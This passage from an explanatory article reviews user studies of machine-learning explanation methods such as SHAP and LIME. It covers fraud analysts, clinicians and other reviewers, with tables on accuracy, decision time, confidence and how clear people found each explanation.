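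The explanations did change what people thought about. For one pupil, SHAP gave a large attribution to the number of absences. Of the 20 people who didn't see the explanation, 2 mentioned absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw it. Weerts and colleagues conclude that large attributions can draw people's attention to facts they would otherwise ignore, even if this doesn't make their decisions more accurate.

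### Results in favour of explanations

Several studies have found that explanations help people. Weerts and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which Shapley-based explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what a model would do. According to Nguyen and colleagues, attributions have also helped people classify texts and detect fake reviews. In one of the text studies, however, people improved because explanations made them more willing to accept the model's answer, whether right or wrong. This helps when the model is usually more accurate than the person, but it doesn't help people catch the model's mistakes.

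Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues discuss two favourable studies with professionals in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. In one, a 2018 study, Lundberg and colleagues found that anaesthesiologists were better at predicting dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery when they had a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation. But the study compared these results only with the doctors' unaided predictions, so the model's prediction alone may have produced the whole improvement.

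The other study, by Jesus and colleagues in 2021, did separate the two. Three fraud analysts reviewed online purchases and were significantly more accurate with explanations. However, half of the purchases were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see, and mistakes on cheap and expensive purchases counted equally.

### Fraud analysts under realistic conditions

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated that experiment in 2024 with the same analysts and company, but with new purchases and a realistic fraud rate of 15%. The analysts could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 purchases under each of seven conditions. Two of these were placebos, one highlighting random features and the other irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

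Amarasinghe and colleagues measured lost revenue by counting a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase's value and a wrongly declined purchase as a loss of 0.8 times its value. The table shows the total loss as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per purchase | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% |
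| Details and model score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% |
| Score and Tree SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% |
| Score and Saabas | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 80.9% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83.2% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81.2% |

The model's score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding an explanation didn't significantly change the revenue lost or the accuracy, but Tree SHAP and Saabas slowed the analysts down by about 15 seconds per purchase. Tree SHAP and Saabas also didn't differ significantly from each other, even though only Tree SHAP treats interchangeable features equally.

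The analysts said they were sure of their decisions over 10 percentage points more often with the real explanations than with the score alone. They were less confident with the two placebos, so they could tell sensible explanations from nonsense, but their decisions were no better with the sensible ones.

The analysts saw Tree SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, so they had more practice by the time they reached the placebos. That could partly explain why they were slower with Tree SHAP, though it wouldn't explain why their confidence fell with the placebos.

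The experiment was also small for measuring how well people catch fraud. At a fraud rate of 15%, each condition had only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38% with Tree SHAP, but chance could produce a gap of that size. The study provides no evidence that explanations helped, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that researchers should design explanations for specific jobs, and the analysts wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions.

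### Which metrics predict what people find clear?

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compares automatic metrics with people's reactions to eight kinds of Shapley value, which differ in the background data they use. Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets, including real card payments. They decided whether each case was risky, then rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

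In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means better ratings. Clarity ratings are compared with those for the average explanation, and confidence ratings with those given without an explanation. "Separate marginal" draws each hidden feature independently, and "filtered" uses only background examples with certain model outputs.

| Background | Sparsity, average rank (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity, odds ratio | Confidence, odds ratio |
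|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 3.97 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Feature means | 4.39 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform random values | 5.25 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 4.40 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Separate marginal | 4.98 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 5.68 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 5.17 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered | 2.15 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

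The filtered version was the sparsest and did best on insertion, while the all-zeros version did best on deletion. People found both confusing. The version people found clearest tied for last on insertion. An analysis of individual cases that controlled for difficulty found that better scores on the standard metrics weren't associated with higher clarity or confidence, and that sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence.

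Deletion and insertion may still measure faithfulness despite these results. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would confuse most doctors, so there is little reason to expect faithfulness to predict clarity. The sparsity result is more surprising, because researchers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to understand. But every participant saw a chart of just four features, however many had sizeable attributions, so a sparser explanation didn't give them less to read. The study didn't test whether cutting a chart from twenty bars to four would help.

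None of the eight versions significantly changed the accuracy of people's decisions, but here too the estimates are imprecise. For the clearest version, they are compatible with a change in the odds of a correct decision from a 19% fall to a 74% rise. According to the paper's abstract, explanations consistently increased confidence. All eight odds ratios for confidence are above 1, but only four of the increases are statistically significant at the 5% level.

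The conditional and counterfactual versions raised people's confidence most, but they were also the least accurately calculated and often ranked the wrong feature first. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values. They then compared these estimates with a slower, more precise calculation. The top feature matched in 90% of cases for the all-zeros and filtered versions, but in only 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one.
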